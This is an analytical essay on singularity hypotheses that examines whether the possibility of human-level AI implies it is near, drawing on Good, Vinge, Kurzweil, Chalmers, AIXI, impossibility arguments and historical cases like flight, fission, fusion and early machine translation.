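# Singularity hypotheses: does the possibility of human-level AI mean that it is near?

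## What singularity hypotheses claim

A singularity hypothesis is the claim that some quantity, usually the intelligence of machines, will grow at an accelerating rate until it causes a sharp break in human history. In the best-known version, people first build human-level AI, meaning AI that can do essentially all the intellectual work people can do. Many writers call this artificial general intelligence, or AGI. That AI then builds better AI, which is even better at building AI. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. If the loop speeds up so much that years of AI progress take months or less, the result is an intelligence explosion. This leads to superintelligence, AI far better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. The period between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence is called takeoff.

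The writers who started the discussion of the singularity argued for different claims. People often hear these claims as a single argument that human-level AI is possible, so it is near, and so what follows will be fast, but the original writers did not argue quite like that.

### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The usual starting point is Good (1965), *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, in which the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so Good argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, those machines could design still better ones, and there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to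 make, provided it was "docile enough" to tell them how to keep it under control. Muehlhauser (2012), in the timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity*, lists earlier versions of the idea from Alan Turing in 1951, who expected thinking machines to surpass people before long, and from Good in 1959.

In this passage, Good claims only that the explosion follows if the machine exists. He guessed separately that the machine would probably exist before 2000. The passage also starts from a machine already far above any human, so it does not by itself cover the step from human level upwards. Good addressed that step only in a remark about cost. The scientist B. V. Bowden had said on British television in 1962 that a machine with a man's intelligence would be pointless, since there is an easier way to make human brains. Good agreed that it would be uneconomical but thought it "fairly probable", without giving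 a calculation, that at double the cost the machine could be ultraintelligent.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, popularized the term "singularity". John von Neumann had used it in conversation in the 1950s, apparently about ordinary technical progress. Vinge's essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) adopts Good's idea of a runaway increase in intelligence but emphasizes the arrival of greater-than-human minds by any route. It lists four routes: AI, computer networks that "wake up" together with their users, very close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the human intellect. Vinge describes the singularity as a limit on prediction, the point where "our models must be discarded and a new reality rules".

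Vinge also wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". He argued that every advance in automation brings such a competitive advantage that a ban would only ensure that somebody else got there first. This argument leaves the date open, and he based his estimate of the date on the steady improvement of computer hardware. But he also described how it could fail to happen. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the hardware of 1993 might have been ten orders of magnitude short of a brain, and progress could level off before a singularity.

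In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2001) argued that each stage of an evolutionary process, biological or technical, supplies the tools for the next, so that progress keeps getting faster. He estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles about every ten years, and concluded that the twenty-first century would bring some 20,000 years of progress at the pace of 2000. The figure can be reproduced by letting the ten decades run at 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 1,024 times the 2000 pace, which adds up to 20,460 years. His argument doesn't need an ultraintelligent machine to start the acceleration, which he says began with the first cells and produces machine intelligence along the way. In *The Six Epochs*, the first chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) adds that people will merge with their technology rather than fall behind it.

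So a reader can believe one of these and reject the other two. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a defender of the intelligence explosion, complained in a 2007 post for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group on AI risk, that people mash them up into "Singularity paste". He thought the ideas support each other in their mild forms but contradict each other in their strong forms. For example, suppose someone predicts what 2099 will be like by extending today's hardware curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. This contradicts Vinge, who held that no such prediction is possible. It also contradicts Good, since smarter designers should make hardware improve faster than the curve predicts.

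### A quantity, its growth and a break

Eden, Steinhart and colleagues (2012), in *Singularity Hypotheses*, offer a scheme that helps to distinguish versions of the hypothesis. The philosopher David Thorstad, who rejects the hypothesis, uses this scheme in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). In his version, a singularity hypothesis must specify a quantity and include the claims that the quantity's growth will accelerate and that this acceleration will lead to a discontinuity in human history.

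Kurzweil is the clearest about what is growing and how fast. He argues that the pace of technology is increasing, and plots computing speed per dollar as an example. It doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year after that. Good describes growth in the intelligence of machines but gives no rate. Vinge says little about the quantity or the rate, except that he expects each advance to come sooner than the last, and much more about the break.

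Intelligence is hard to measure because it has no agreed unit. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers notes that if the argument for an explosion works on one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled measure, perhaps a logarithmic one. He also shows that the argument can do without the concept of intelligence. It needs some ability, perhaps programming, that lets a system with more of it build systems with more still. It also needs a link between that ability and things people care about, such as doing science. The link may hold for some of these things and not others, and Chalmers finds it more plausible for science than for happiness.

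Exponential growth is constant in percentage terms, but its absolute increases get larger, as when a quantity goes from 1 to 2 and then from 2 to 4. It can still be slow. Thorstad calculates that a thousandfold increase takes almost 350 years at 2 percent a year, but twenty years if the quantity doubles every two years. Most models of an explosion assume faster-than-exponential growth, with a curve that would reach infinity at a finite date. Such growth also has to continue long enough to matter. As a warning, Thorstad cites a 1960 model in which the world's population became infinite by 2026. Near the end of that year, the population is a little over eight billion.

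Some philosophers object to the word "singularity" itself. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function has no finite value, as with 1/*x* at *x* = 0. One argument about AI leads to such a point. Suppose computing speed doubles with every two years of design work, and machines do the designing. The first doubling takes two years, the second takes one because the designers now run twice as fast, and the third takes six months. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, speed passes every finite level within four years. Chalmers grants that no physical machine can do this. The philosophers object that if the word is not meant literally, it means only that something very big is coming.

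The objection seems fair when applied to the word "singularity". When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said in July 2026 that "we are now in the singularity", he also described a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is close to Kurzweil's idea and far from Good's. But the objection is weak against a hypothesis that states what is growing and how fast. The claim that "AI software will double in efficiency every two months for two years" is true or false whatever one calls it, and it involves nothing infinite. If a model's growth curve does run to infinity, the model must have stopped applying by that point. In a list of questions for a European conference on computing and philosophy, Eden (2010) asked, "What, if anything, can be said to be accelerating?" Newer work tries to answer this. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* treats improvements in AI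 software, in chip technology and in chip production as separate feedback loops, any of which might turn out too weak.

### Chalmers's three premises

Chalmers's paper is the most careful statement of Good's idea as an argument with premises that one can accept or deny. He uses "AI" for a system at least as intelligent as an average human, which is a lower bar than human-level AI as defined above. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. In slightly reworded form, the premises are:

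1. AI will exist before long, barring defeaters.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, barring defeaters.

It follows that superintelligence will exist before too long, barring defeaters.

In Chalmers's argument, "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, though he thinks "within years" would not be unreasonable. "Before too long" is the sum of the three periods. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they have to create other intelligent systems. Examples include a nuclear war, a loss of interest and a deliberate ban. He keeps the definition narrow because the argument would be trivially true if a defeater were anything that prevents superintelligence.

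One weakness, which Chalmers admits in a footnote, is that a shortage of resources can count either as a defeater or as a sign that the capacity was never there. A world too poor to build AI would make premise 1 false on the second reading but not on the first.

For premise 1 he relies on the brain being a kind of machine and on evolution having produced intelligence without a designer. For premise 2 he argues that the method behind the first AI will probably be "extendible", meaning easy to improve, as most computer programs are and human reproduction is not. (A perfect copy of a brain might not be extendible either, though he expects it would help researchers find a method that is.)

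Premise 3 is Good's argument rewritten as a mathematical induction. Each system that is significantly more intelligent than its maker can make another that is significantly more intelligent than itself, and enough such steps lead to superintelligence. The induction depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, which says that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. He regards this as the most crucial assumption and gives an example of how it could fail. Suppose a 10 percent gain in intelligence leads to a 5 percent gain in the next generation, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Each generation would still improve on the last, but the total gain would never exceed about 21 percent, so there would be no explosion.

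The induction also doesn't specify how long each generation would take to produce a better one. To get "soon after", Chalmers adds a separate premise, that AI+ would run on hardware much faster than a brain. The argument doesn't show that AI is near either, and he did not think it did. In 2010 he put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

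### From possible to near to fast

Much of the confusion comes from the word "possible", which covers claims of very different strength. A railway tunnel under the Atlantic, for example, is logically possible because its description contains no contradiction, and physically possible because no law of nature forbids it. It is technically feasible if engineers have, or could soon develop, the methods to build it, and affordable if someone is able and willing to pay. Even a feasible, affordable tunnel is likely soon only if people will actually set about building it. Here, "possible in principle" means logically and physically possible, whatever the cost and whether or not anyone knows how to do it. "Feasible" means that people have, or can soon get, the methods, the money and the time.

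Early writers on thinking machines were sometimes clear about which grade of possibility they meant. The cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby thought that machines could surpass human intellectual powers, and in *Design for an Intelligence-Amplifier* (1956) he called such machines possible "in the sense that their building can start today". This is a claim of feasibility, which is much bolder than saying that no law of nature forbids them. Good was more cautious about funding. He reckoned that at ten dollars per artificial neuron, simulating a whole man might cost a hundred billion dollars. He doubted that anyone would put up more than about 100 million pounds, and thought even that might be hard to raise "without first building the machine!"

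None of these grades implies the next, though the popular argument treats them as if they did. To show that human-level AI is near, and not just possible, we need facts about methods, costs and effort that we can't get from arguments about brains or physics. Whether progress would then be fast depends on how much each improvement in AI helps with the next one and how long each round takes. Thorstad similarly argues that showing that a long run of very fast growth is physically possible gives little reason to expect it.

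Each step can fail while the others hold. Human-level AI could be possible and two hundred years away, and still lead to superintelligence within months of its arrival. It could also arrive next year and then improve only steadily for decades, because the remaining problems get harder as fast as the researchers get better. Thorstad is willing to grant that AI may approach human intelligence, but disputes the growth that is supposed to follow. A bad argument for a step is also not evidence against it, so if someone argues badly that human-level AI is near, the date remains as uncertain as it was before.

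Singularity hypotheses depend less on human-level AI than they seem to. Even if machines could never match people, Vinge's biological route to greater intelligence would still be possible. Chalmers also notes that a system well below human level could start the loop if it were good enough at building its successor.

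## What the arguments for possibility establish

The two main arguments that machines could reach human-level intelligence both start from the human brain, which already has it. One is based on what a brain is, and the other on how brains came about.

### Copying a brain

Chalmers sets out the emulation argument in three premises. The human brain is a machine, meaning a system of parts that interact according to laws. Before long, people will be able to emulate it by simulating its internal processes closely enough to reproduce roughly how its owner would behave. If they emulate it, the result will be human-level AI.

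The first premise fits what biologists know about every other organ. Denying it usually means holding that something nonphysical steers the brain in a way no machine could copy. Chalmers has some sympathy for the view that consciousness is nonphysical, but he sees little evidence for this stronger claim. He still doesn't regard the matter as entirely settled.

The second premise combines a claim about physics with a claim about time. The physical claim is that a computer can simulate the brain's processes as closely as one likes. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) explicitly bases this claim on the assumption that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) can calculate everything in nature, "including the human mind and body". He gives no further argument for this conjecture, which most researchers accept but nobody has proved.

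The claim about time, "before long", doesn't follow from the physics. In a reply to his critics, Chalmers guesses that people will be able to simulate brain cells and their connections very well by 2100. He allows another century for the remaining details of the brain and one more for the body and its surroundings, though he admits that these guesses "are not science".

One objection to the third premise, from the philosophers John Searle and Ned Block, is that an emulated brain might behave like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers sets this objection aside by measuring intelligence purely by behavior. That seems fair here, since a machine that designs better machines could start an intelligence explosion whether or not it understands anything.

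The emulation argument does suggest a method that needs little theory of how thinking works, but it leaves open how much detail a copy of the brain needs. According to figures cited in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), the most detailed models of a neuron take over a million times as much computing as simple ones.

### What evolution shows

The evolutionary argument is that a blind process produced human intelligence, so designers who can think ahead should be able to produce it too, and much faster. The roboticist Hans Moravec compared this to flight. Birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it.

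The evolution of human intelligence shows that matter can be intelligent. But people who cite it usually want to show that building intelligence is not extremely hard, and Shulman and Bostrom distinguish two arguments for that. The first is that engineers could rerun evolution on computers. This would take more computing power than another century of Moore's law could supply, unless engineers made the search vastly more efficient. The second is that a problem evolution could solve can't be too hard for engineers. This requires a premise about how good engineers are, which can't come from biology, and anyone confident enough in AI researchers would not need the evolutionary argument.

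Both versions also assume that intelligence was not extremely hard for evolution to produce, and our own existence is poor evidence for that. Whether human-level intelligence evolves on most planets with life or on only one in 10^1000, everyone who wonders how hard it was to evolve lives on a planet where it did.

How much this weakens the argument depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Shulman and Bostrom illustrate it with a coin toss. On heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. On tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms 1 to 1,000. You know this setup and find yourself in one of the first ten rooms. Under the "self-sampling assumption", you reason as if you were randomly chosen from the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms if the coin landed heads, but only 1 percent are if it landed tails, so the probability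 of heads is 100/101. Under the "self-indication assumption", your existence also favors hypotheses with more observers. You would then start out thinking tails a hundred times as likely as heads, and learning your room number would bring you back to even odds.

The second assumption makes easy evolution about 10^1000 times as probable as extremely hard evolution, because easy evolution would produce that many more observers like us. Almost no biological evidence could outweigh this. Chalmers is fairly sympathetic to the assumption, but it is hard to be comfortable with a principle that settles a biological question with so little biological evidence. If we assume only self-sampling, we have to look at the evolutionary record.

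The selection effect guarantees that each step needed for intelligence happened once among our own ancestors, but not that anything similar happened elsewhere. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability, is therefore real evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also developed memory, visual communication and tool use. According to the review *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, crows and parrots have abilities on a par with those of chimpanzees, though their brains weigh 1 to 25 grams and chimpanzees' weigh around 400. The bird and mammal lineages separated about 324 million years ago and developed very different forebrains.

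So getting from a primitive nervous system to a clever animal probably doesn't require extraordinary luck. However, the common ancestors might have been lucky, for example in having neurons at all. An octopus's way of thinking might also be incapable of leading to human-level intelligence. Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, doubt that the abilities are the same across species. They argue that researchers look for human traits such as planning and reasoning, and treat differences in bodies and senses as a nuisance, even though those differences are part of how each animal thinks. If they are right, the crow and the chimpanzee are weaker evidence of a common solution, though flexible behavior still evolved more than once.

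The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that if intelligence usually evolved quickly, we should have appeared early in Earth's habitable period, but we appeared late. He also saw no reason for the typical time to match the habitable period. He concluded that intelligence usually takes far longer than that to evolve, so on most planets it does not evolve in time. In his model, evolution has to complete several "hard steps", each of which would typically take longer than the time available. The chance of completing *n* such steps within a time *t* is proportional to *t* to the power *n*.

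The time intelligence took to evolve on Earth limits how many hard steps there were. Suppose Earth is habitable for 5.5 billion years and intelligence took 4.4 billion, or 80 percent of that. Among planets where intelligence evolves in time, the share where it evolves this early is 0.8 to the power *n*, where *n* is the number of hard steps. That is 21 percent for seven steps but only about 1 percent for twenty. The calculation can't show how hard each step was, because it includes only planets where every step happened in time. But it does make it unlikely that more than one hard step occurred in the six million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. That matters for AI because engineers don't have to repeat earlier steps such as the origin of life.

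Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2024), in *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life*, propose that there may have been no hard steps, and that humans appeared late because Earth took billions of years to become suitable for them and some of their ancestors. Steps that look unique may have happened several times, with the other lineages dying out or losing to the first. For example, complex cells turned a captured bacterium into a permanent organ of photosynthesis at least twice, though biologists long thought it had happened only once. The second case was an amoeba, about 100 million years ago. Only three species of this kind of amoeba are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years earlier, we would probably never have known about them. Mills and colleagues offer their proposal as a testable alternative and don't claim to have refuted Carter.

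Shulman and Bostrom conclude that, without the self-indication assumption, intelligence could still be extremely hard to evolve, but the evidence rules out many specific ways it could be hard. After reading them, Chalmers made the evolutionary argument secondary to the one from emulation. This seems right, because we have the brain to copy even if it evolved by a very unlikely accident.

### An ideal agent that no computer can run

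AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, shows that defining an agent gives little evidence that it can be built. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-authored, treats AIXI as the theoretical upper limit of machine intelligence.

AIXI and its environment take turns. AIXI acts, then receives an observation and a numerical reward. It doesn't know which environment it is in, so it considers every environment that a computer program could produce, and gives simpler ones more weight:

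ξ(*e* | *a*) = Σ w(ν) × ν(*e* | *a*), with w(ν) = 2^(−K(ν))

Here ν is a possible environment, and ν(*e* | *a*) is the probability that it would respond to the actions *a* with the observations and rewards *e*. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for that environment. An environment whose shortest program is ten bits longer than another's starts with 1/1,024 of the other's weight. The sum ξ is AIXI's overall prediction. As observations come in, AIXI shifts weight towards the environments that predicted them. It always takes the action with the highest expected total reward under ξ.

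By this definition, no agent can get a higher expected reward than AIXI, averaged over the weighted environments, but AIXI might still do badly in a particular one. The weights depend on the choice of programming language, and *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) cites earlier proofs that AIXI may never come to act optimally if the weights are badly chosen.

No computer can run AIXI, because that would require determining what every possible program does, including whether a program that has stopped producing output will ever produce more. Alan Turing proved that no general method can determine this. In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm", but says that it is computable in the limit, which would mean that a program could keep revising its estimate of AIXI's next action and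 eventually settle on the right one. In *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015), Leike and Hutter proved that even this is impossible. One obstacle is that a program can't always determine whether two actions are exactly equally good. They also showed that the estimates eventually settle for a modified version of AIXI that accepts nearly optimal actions, though nobody could know when the program had made its last revision.

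Simple approximations of AIXI need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for steady gains in intelligence. Genewein and colleagues compare the theory to thermodynamics, since understanding thermodynamics doesn't immediately enable anyone to build a modern engine. They see a resemblance between AIXI's prediction step and the training of large models to predict text, and take this as some support for current methods. But they call the case incomplete and inconclusive, and say the theory is not the main driver of modern AI. Nobody in 2000 could have used Hutter's definition to work out whether human-level AI was twenty or five hundred years away.

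### Arguments that it is impossible

The logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that any consistent set of formal rules strong enough for basic arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that this separates minds from machines. A machine that proves theorems follows such rules, so there is a true statement that it can't prove. A person who understands Gödel's proof can see that the statement is true, so the person can't be that machine, or any other. The physicist Roger Penrose also holds that no computation can emulate human thought, and he suggests that the brain uses quantum processes that no computer can reproduce.

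The argument's weak point is the word "consistent". We can see that the statement is true only if we know that the machine's rules never lead to a contradiction, and nobody has shown that people could know this about rules complicated enough to match a human mind. Chalmers adds that Penrose still regards the brain as a physical mechanism, so even if Penrose were right, engineers might build a device that uses the same quantum processes. His argument would rule out ordinary computers but not machines in general. It also matters less in practice than it once seemed to. Genewein and colleagues' list of recent AI achievements includes a computer-checked proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, an open problem about quantum computers. Computers can evidently do a good deal of research mathematics, even if mathematical insight requires something beyond computation.

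The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued from 1972 that human skill comes from having a body and coping with real situations, not from following rules. An experienced driver, for example, brakes without consulting a list of instructions. This was a serious objection to the AI of the time, which consisted largely of programs that applied explicit rules to symbols, but it applies only to that method. As Chalmers notes, Dreyfus allowed that the brain might work more like a neural network, which engineers can build. They can also give an AI a robot body, or simulate a body and its surroundings, at extra cost.

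Barton and Barrett, writing about animals rather than machines, doubt that there is any line between perceiving and thinking, because brain areas that process vision also take part in attention, working memory and handling numbers. If they are right, engineers could not copy the "thinking part" of a brain first and attach the senses later. They would have to copy more of the brain, which would make the task harder but not impossible.

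Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith make a broader case in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. According to Rapaport's (2023) reconstruction in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, they hold that the only way to engineer human-level intelligence is to emulate the human brain in software, which requires a mathematical model that predicts the brain's behavior. But the brain, they argue, is a complex system whose behavior depends on a long history, and any approximate model diverges from it exponentially fast. They conclude that human-level AI is as impossible as a perpetual motion machine.

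Rapaport replies that Landgrebe and Smith show only that no known mathematics can emulate human intelligence. A perpetual motion machine would break the laws of physics, but they have no comparable proof against AI and rely partly on the opinions of famous physicists. He also denies that AI needs a perfect emulation, since people themselves manage with incomplete models of the world. Human intelligence covers a range, and a machine only has to fall within it, by any method.

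This second reply is stronger. The drift matters for predicting what a particular person will do on a given day, but an emulated brain that has drifted from its original could still be just as clever, just as a weather model that has lost track of the real weather can still produce realistic weather. Landgrebe and Smith also wrote that nobody could even begin to collect enough data to train a neural network to respond appropriately in any conversation. In 2023 Rapaport, who doesn't think that ChatGPT understands what it writes, observed that it arguably does respond appropriately in any conversation.

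### What each argument yields

| Argument | Existence | Cost | Method | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emulation | Possible if the brain is a machine that people can simulate or rebuild | Unknown, since nobody knows how much detail is enough | Copy a brain | None; Chalmers's centuries are a guess |
| Evolution | Matter can be intelligent | Enormous if people rerun evolution, otherwise unknown | Trial and selection, or none in particular | None |
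| AIXI | An exact definition, but no machine that fits it | Beyond any finite amount; approximations quickly become expensive | None that is practical | None |
| Lucas and Penrose | At most rules out ordinary computers | Unknown | Perhaps new physics | None |
| Dreyfus | Doesn't rule it out | Higher if AI needs a body | Not explicit rules alone | None |
| Landgrebe and Smith | No proof that it is impossible | Perhaps very high for exact emulation | Something other than exact emulation | None |

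## What the step from possible to near requires

None of the arguments for possibility comes with a date, so anyone who concludes from them that human-level AI is near must be relying on something else. The cognitive scientist Iris van Rooij and her colleagues, who doubt that people can build such AI, stress that possibility in principle is not enough. With its hidden premises written out, the inference looks something like this:

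1. Human-level AI is possible in principle.
2. Researchers know a method that would produce it, or will soon find one.
3. The method costs no more than somebody can soon pay.
4. People keep up the work and the funding for long enough.
5. No obstacle holds them up for long.

So human-level AI is near.

The inference is invalid without premises 2 to 5, and in each of the following cases the lack of just one was enough to break it. In 1700 anyone could see from birds that flight was possible, but nobody knew a method that would work for people. Chess is finite, so a computer could settle whether White can always win simply by tracing every line of play, but with something like 10^44 possible positions, no computer that anyone could build would come close to finishing. Nobody has walked on the Moon since 1972, because the United States stopped paying for the missions. In 1984 the US health secretary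 hoped to have a vaccine against the AIDS virus ready for testing in about two years. Researchers knew how to make vaccines, had money and kept working, but the virus mutates very fast and there is still no approved vaccine.

Each premise needs its own evidence. Premise 2 gains support if a method keeps producing better results as researchers apply it on a larger scale. Premise 3 requires estimating how much computing power and data the method needs and comparing that with budgets and prices. For premise 4, one can look at who is paying and what might make them stop. Premise 5 is the hardest to support, since nobody can inspect an obstacle before encountering it. The best evidence is probably a record of correct predictions about what a method will achieve next.

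Arguments about brains and evolution provide very little support for premises 2 to 5. If someone did establish those premises, premise 1 would be redundant, because a method that produces human-level AI also proves that such AI is possible.

### How much a proof of possibility is worth

Human-level AI can be near only if it is possible, so

P(near) = P(possible) × P(near given possible)

Suppose that "near" means within twenty years, and that someone is 80 percent sure that human-level AI is possible. If it is possible, they think there is a 12.5 percent chance that it is near. Their overall probability that it is near is 0.8 × 0.125, or 10 percent. Then a philosopher proves that human-level AI is possible, but the proof gives no information about how difficult it is to build. The first factor rises to 1 and the second stays at 0.125, so the overall probability rises from 10 percent to 12.5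 percent.

A proof that human-level AI is possible can multiply the probability that it is near by at most 1/P(possible). That factor is large for someone who thought human-level AI almost certainly impossible, but close to 1 for most forecasters, who already accepted that it is possible.

A demonstration that also reveals a method raises the probability far more than a proof of possibility alone. Suppose the 12.5 percent came from even odds on each of three conditions, with funding assumed: researchers soon find a method, it is then affordable, and no obstacle delays them for long (½ × ½ × ½). Once a prototype shows that a method works, the probability doubles to 25 percent, and if the prototype is also cheap, it doubles again to 50 percent. In this invented example, the proof of possibility added only 2.5 points because it changed none of these three factors.

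Multiplying factors can mislead, because anyone can make an event look unlikely by splitting it into enough steps and giving each one even odds. The probability of each step has to be conditional on the earlier steps having happened. If researchers have already found a method, for example, they will probably find it easier to attract money.

The physicist Michael Nielsen (2011) applied this kind of calculation to the whole hypothesis in *What should a reasonable person believe about the Singularity?* He multiplied the probability of human-level AI within a hundred years, the probability that it would then rapidly improve itself, and the probability that this would transform the world. He thought a reasonable person could put each of the first two anywhere from 0.1 to 0.9 and the third anywhere from 0.2 to 0.9, which gives a product between 0.2 percent and just over 70 percent. He argued that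 more extreme figures would require an insight into human thought and machine intelligence that nobody had.

This is a good argument against near-certainty in either direction, but it doesn't show when human-level AI will arrive. Nobody had the insight to rule out its arrival in any particular year, but not every year in a century can have a probability of at least 10 percent, because the total would be at least 1,000 percent. A minimum of 10 percent seems sensible for a whole century, but only because a century is a long time for researchers to find a method and pay for it. So even this estimate depends on some view about premises 2 to 5.

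### Flight, fission and fusion

Past technologies give some idea of how long the wait between possibility and practice can be.

The English engineer George Cayley worked out the basic layout of the airplane in 1799, with a fixed wing for lift and a separate means of propulsion. For most of the next century, engines remained too heavy for the power they produced. Otto Lilienthal made successful glides from 1891, but died in 1896 after losing control in a gust. The Wright brothers concentrated on control, tested wing shapes in a homemade wind tunnel, and flew with an engine in December 1903.

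In September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford said that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was talking "moonshine". He was right about the method he knew, firing particles at atomic nuclei, because most of the particles missed and the process used far more energy than it released. Leo Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and soon thought of a different method, in which a neutron splits a nucleus and releases two more neutrons, which split two more nuclei. He didn't know of an element that would do this. In December 1938 chemists in Berlin found that uranium splits, and within months physicists had measured more than two neutrons per split. The main remaining problem was to lose few enough neutrons for the reaction to sustain itself. Enrico Fermi's team could measure the losses in small piles of uranium and graphite before building the full-sized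 reactor, which ran on December 2, 1942.

Rutherford was also one of three physicists who first fused heavy hydrogen nuclei in a laboratory, in 1934. Fusion bombs followed in 1952, but nobody sells electricity from fusion yet. In 1955 Homi Bhabha, the president of a United Nations conference on atomic energy, predicted controlled fusion within two decades, but the hot gas kept escaping its magnetic confinement in ways designers had not foreseen. In December 2022 a laboratory in California got 3.15 megajoules of fusion energy from a pellet by hitting it with 2.05 megajoules of laser light, but the lasers had drawn around 300 megajoules from the grid.

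| Technology | Early reason to think it possible | Approach that worked | First success | Wait after that approach appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | Birds | Fixed wing with separate propulsion, 1799 | 1903 | 104 years |
| Nuclear chain reaction | Szilard's idea, 1933 | Splitting uranium, 1938 | 1942 | 4 years |
| Fusion bomb | Laboratory fusion, 1934 | Compression by radiation from a fission bomb, 1951 | 1952 | 1 year |
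| Fusion power plant | Laboratory fusion, 1934 | Not yet known | None | 92 years since 1934 |

Stronger evidence that a machine was possible made no obvious difference to how long it took to build. Birds clearly showed that flight was possible, and the sun runs on fusion. The fusion bomb and the fusion power plant rely on the same physics, so the wait depends on the particular machine and not just on the principle behind it. The chain reaction came quickly because physicists could measure how far they were from achieving it, and because a government at war paid for the work. Flight had to wait for a light engine, which came largely from work on other machines. In fusion research, new obstacles appeared as the experiments got bigger.

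The last column also depends on hindsight. In 1799 nobody could be sure that Cayley had the right approach, and counting from Lilienthal's glides shortens the wait for the airplane to 12 years. AI researchers can't be sure about their current methods either. If those methods are like uranium in 1939, human-level AI may be close, but they could also be like Cayley's wing, which was the right idea but still lacked something essential.

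Four famous cases are also not a fair sample. People remember the airplane because it worked, and fusion power because its delays became notorious. Ideas that were possible in principle but that everyone quietly dropped rarely appear in such lists, which makes the typical wait look shorter than it is. A fair estimate would need a list made before the outcomes were known.

### The first-step fallacy

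People who expect human-level AI soon often cite progress as well as possibility. Progress is better evidence, but it is easy to misread, as the early history of machine translation shows.

In June 1952, the philosopher and linguist Yehoshua Bar-Hillel was probably the only person working more than half-time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, the field had the equivalent of 200 to 250 full-time workers, who spent about three million dollars that year. In *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages*, Bar-Hillel (1960) wrote that early successes had convinced many of them that a working system was "just around the corner". They had solved many problems quickly, and an expert reader could often make sense of the output. But he argued that they had solved only the simplest problems and that the few remaining ones were very hard.

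Bar-Hillel gave an example in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). Little John is looking for his toy box and finds it, and the next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Any reader knows that "pen" here means a playpen, because a toy box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. No dictionary or grammar rule contains that information, so a machine would need general knowledge of the world, which Bar-Hillel compared to a universal encyclopedia.

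He also explained why the workers thought they were nearly done. A twenty-word Russian sentence might have tens of thousands of possible English renderings, counting every combination of word meanings. If a program settles all but four of the words, and each of those four still has three possible meanings, 3^4, or 81, renderings remain. The program seems to have done over 99 percent of the job, but the four remaining words may be the ones that require an understanding of the text. Bar-Hillel connected this with what others had called the "80% fallacy", the mistake of expecting the last 20 percent to take a quarter of the effort of the first 80, when it takes many times as much.

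The optimism did not last. According to an article in Asia Times, an early public demonstration had made people overestimate these systems, partly because the organizers chose favorable Russian sentences. About a decade later, a critical report led to a drastic cut in funding.

Bar-Hillel later spoke of the "fallacy of the first step". *Lessons Learned From Computer Conversations And Taming AI 70 Years Ago* (Forbes, 2023) reports his view that getting from nothing to a bad performance is usually much easier than getting from a bad performance to a good one. For example, the fact that a computer plays the first six or seven moves of a chess game well doesn't show that it can play the rest. In the late 1960s he tested this on a celebrated program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. The program replied within about a second while he followed standard openings. When he deliberately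 played an unusual tenth move, it calculated for a minute and a half and then made a terrible mistake.

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2021) applied the idea to newer systems in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. The first of her four fallacies is the assumption that narrow intelligence lies on a continuum with general intelligence, so that every success on one task is a step towards human-level AI. People had described the chess computer Deep Blue, the quiz-playing system Watson and the language model GPT-3 as such steps. She quotes the engineer Stuart Dreyfus, Hubert Dreyfus's brother, who compared these claims to saying that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Another of her fallacies, the assumption that what is easy for humans will be easy for machines, helps to explain why people misjudge the remaining distance. Walking down a crowded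 sidewalk, for example, has proved harder to automate than chess.

The criticism fits Deep Blue very well, since it could only play chess, but it fits today's language models less well, because a single model can translate, write programs and do research mathematics. These models also have no trouble with Bar-Hillel's sentence, because they learned a great deal of general knowledge from text. Getting past an obstacle that he had named in advance is much better evidence of progress than another success at something easy. It still doesn't show how much is left to do, and Bar-Hillel's warning about the last 20 percent applies to today's models as much as to the systems of the 1950s.

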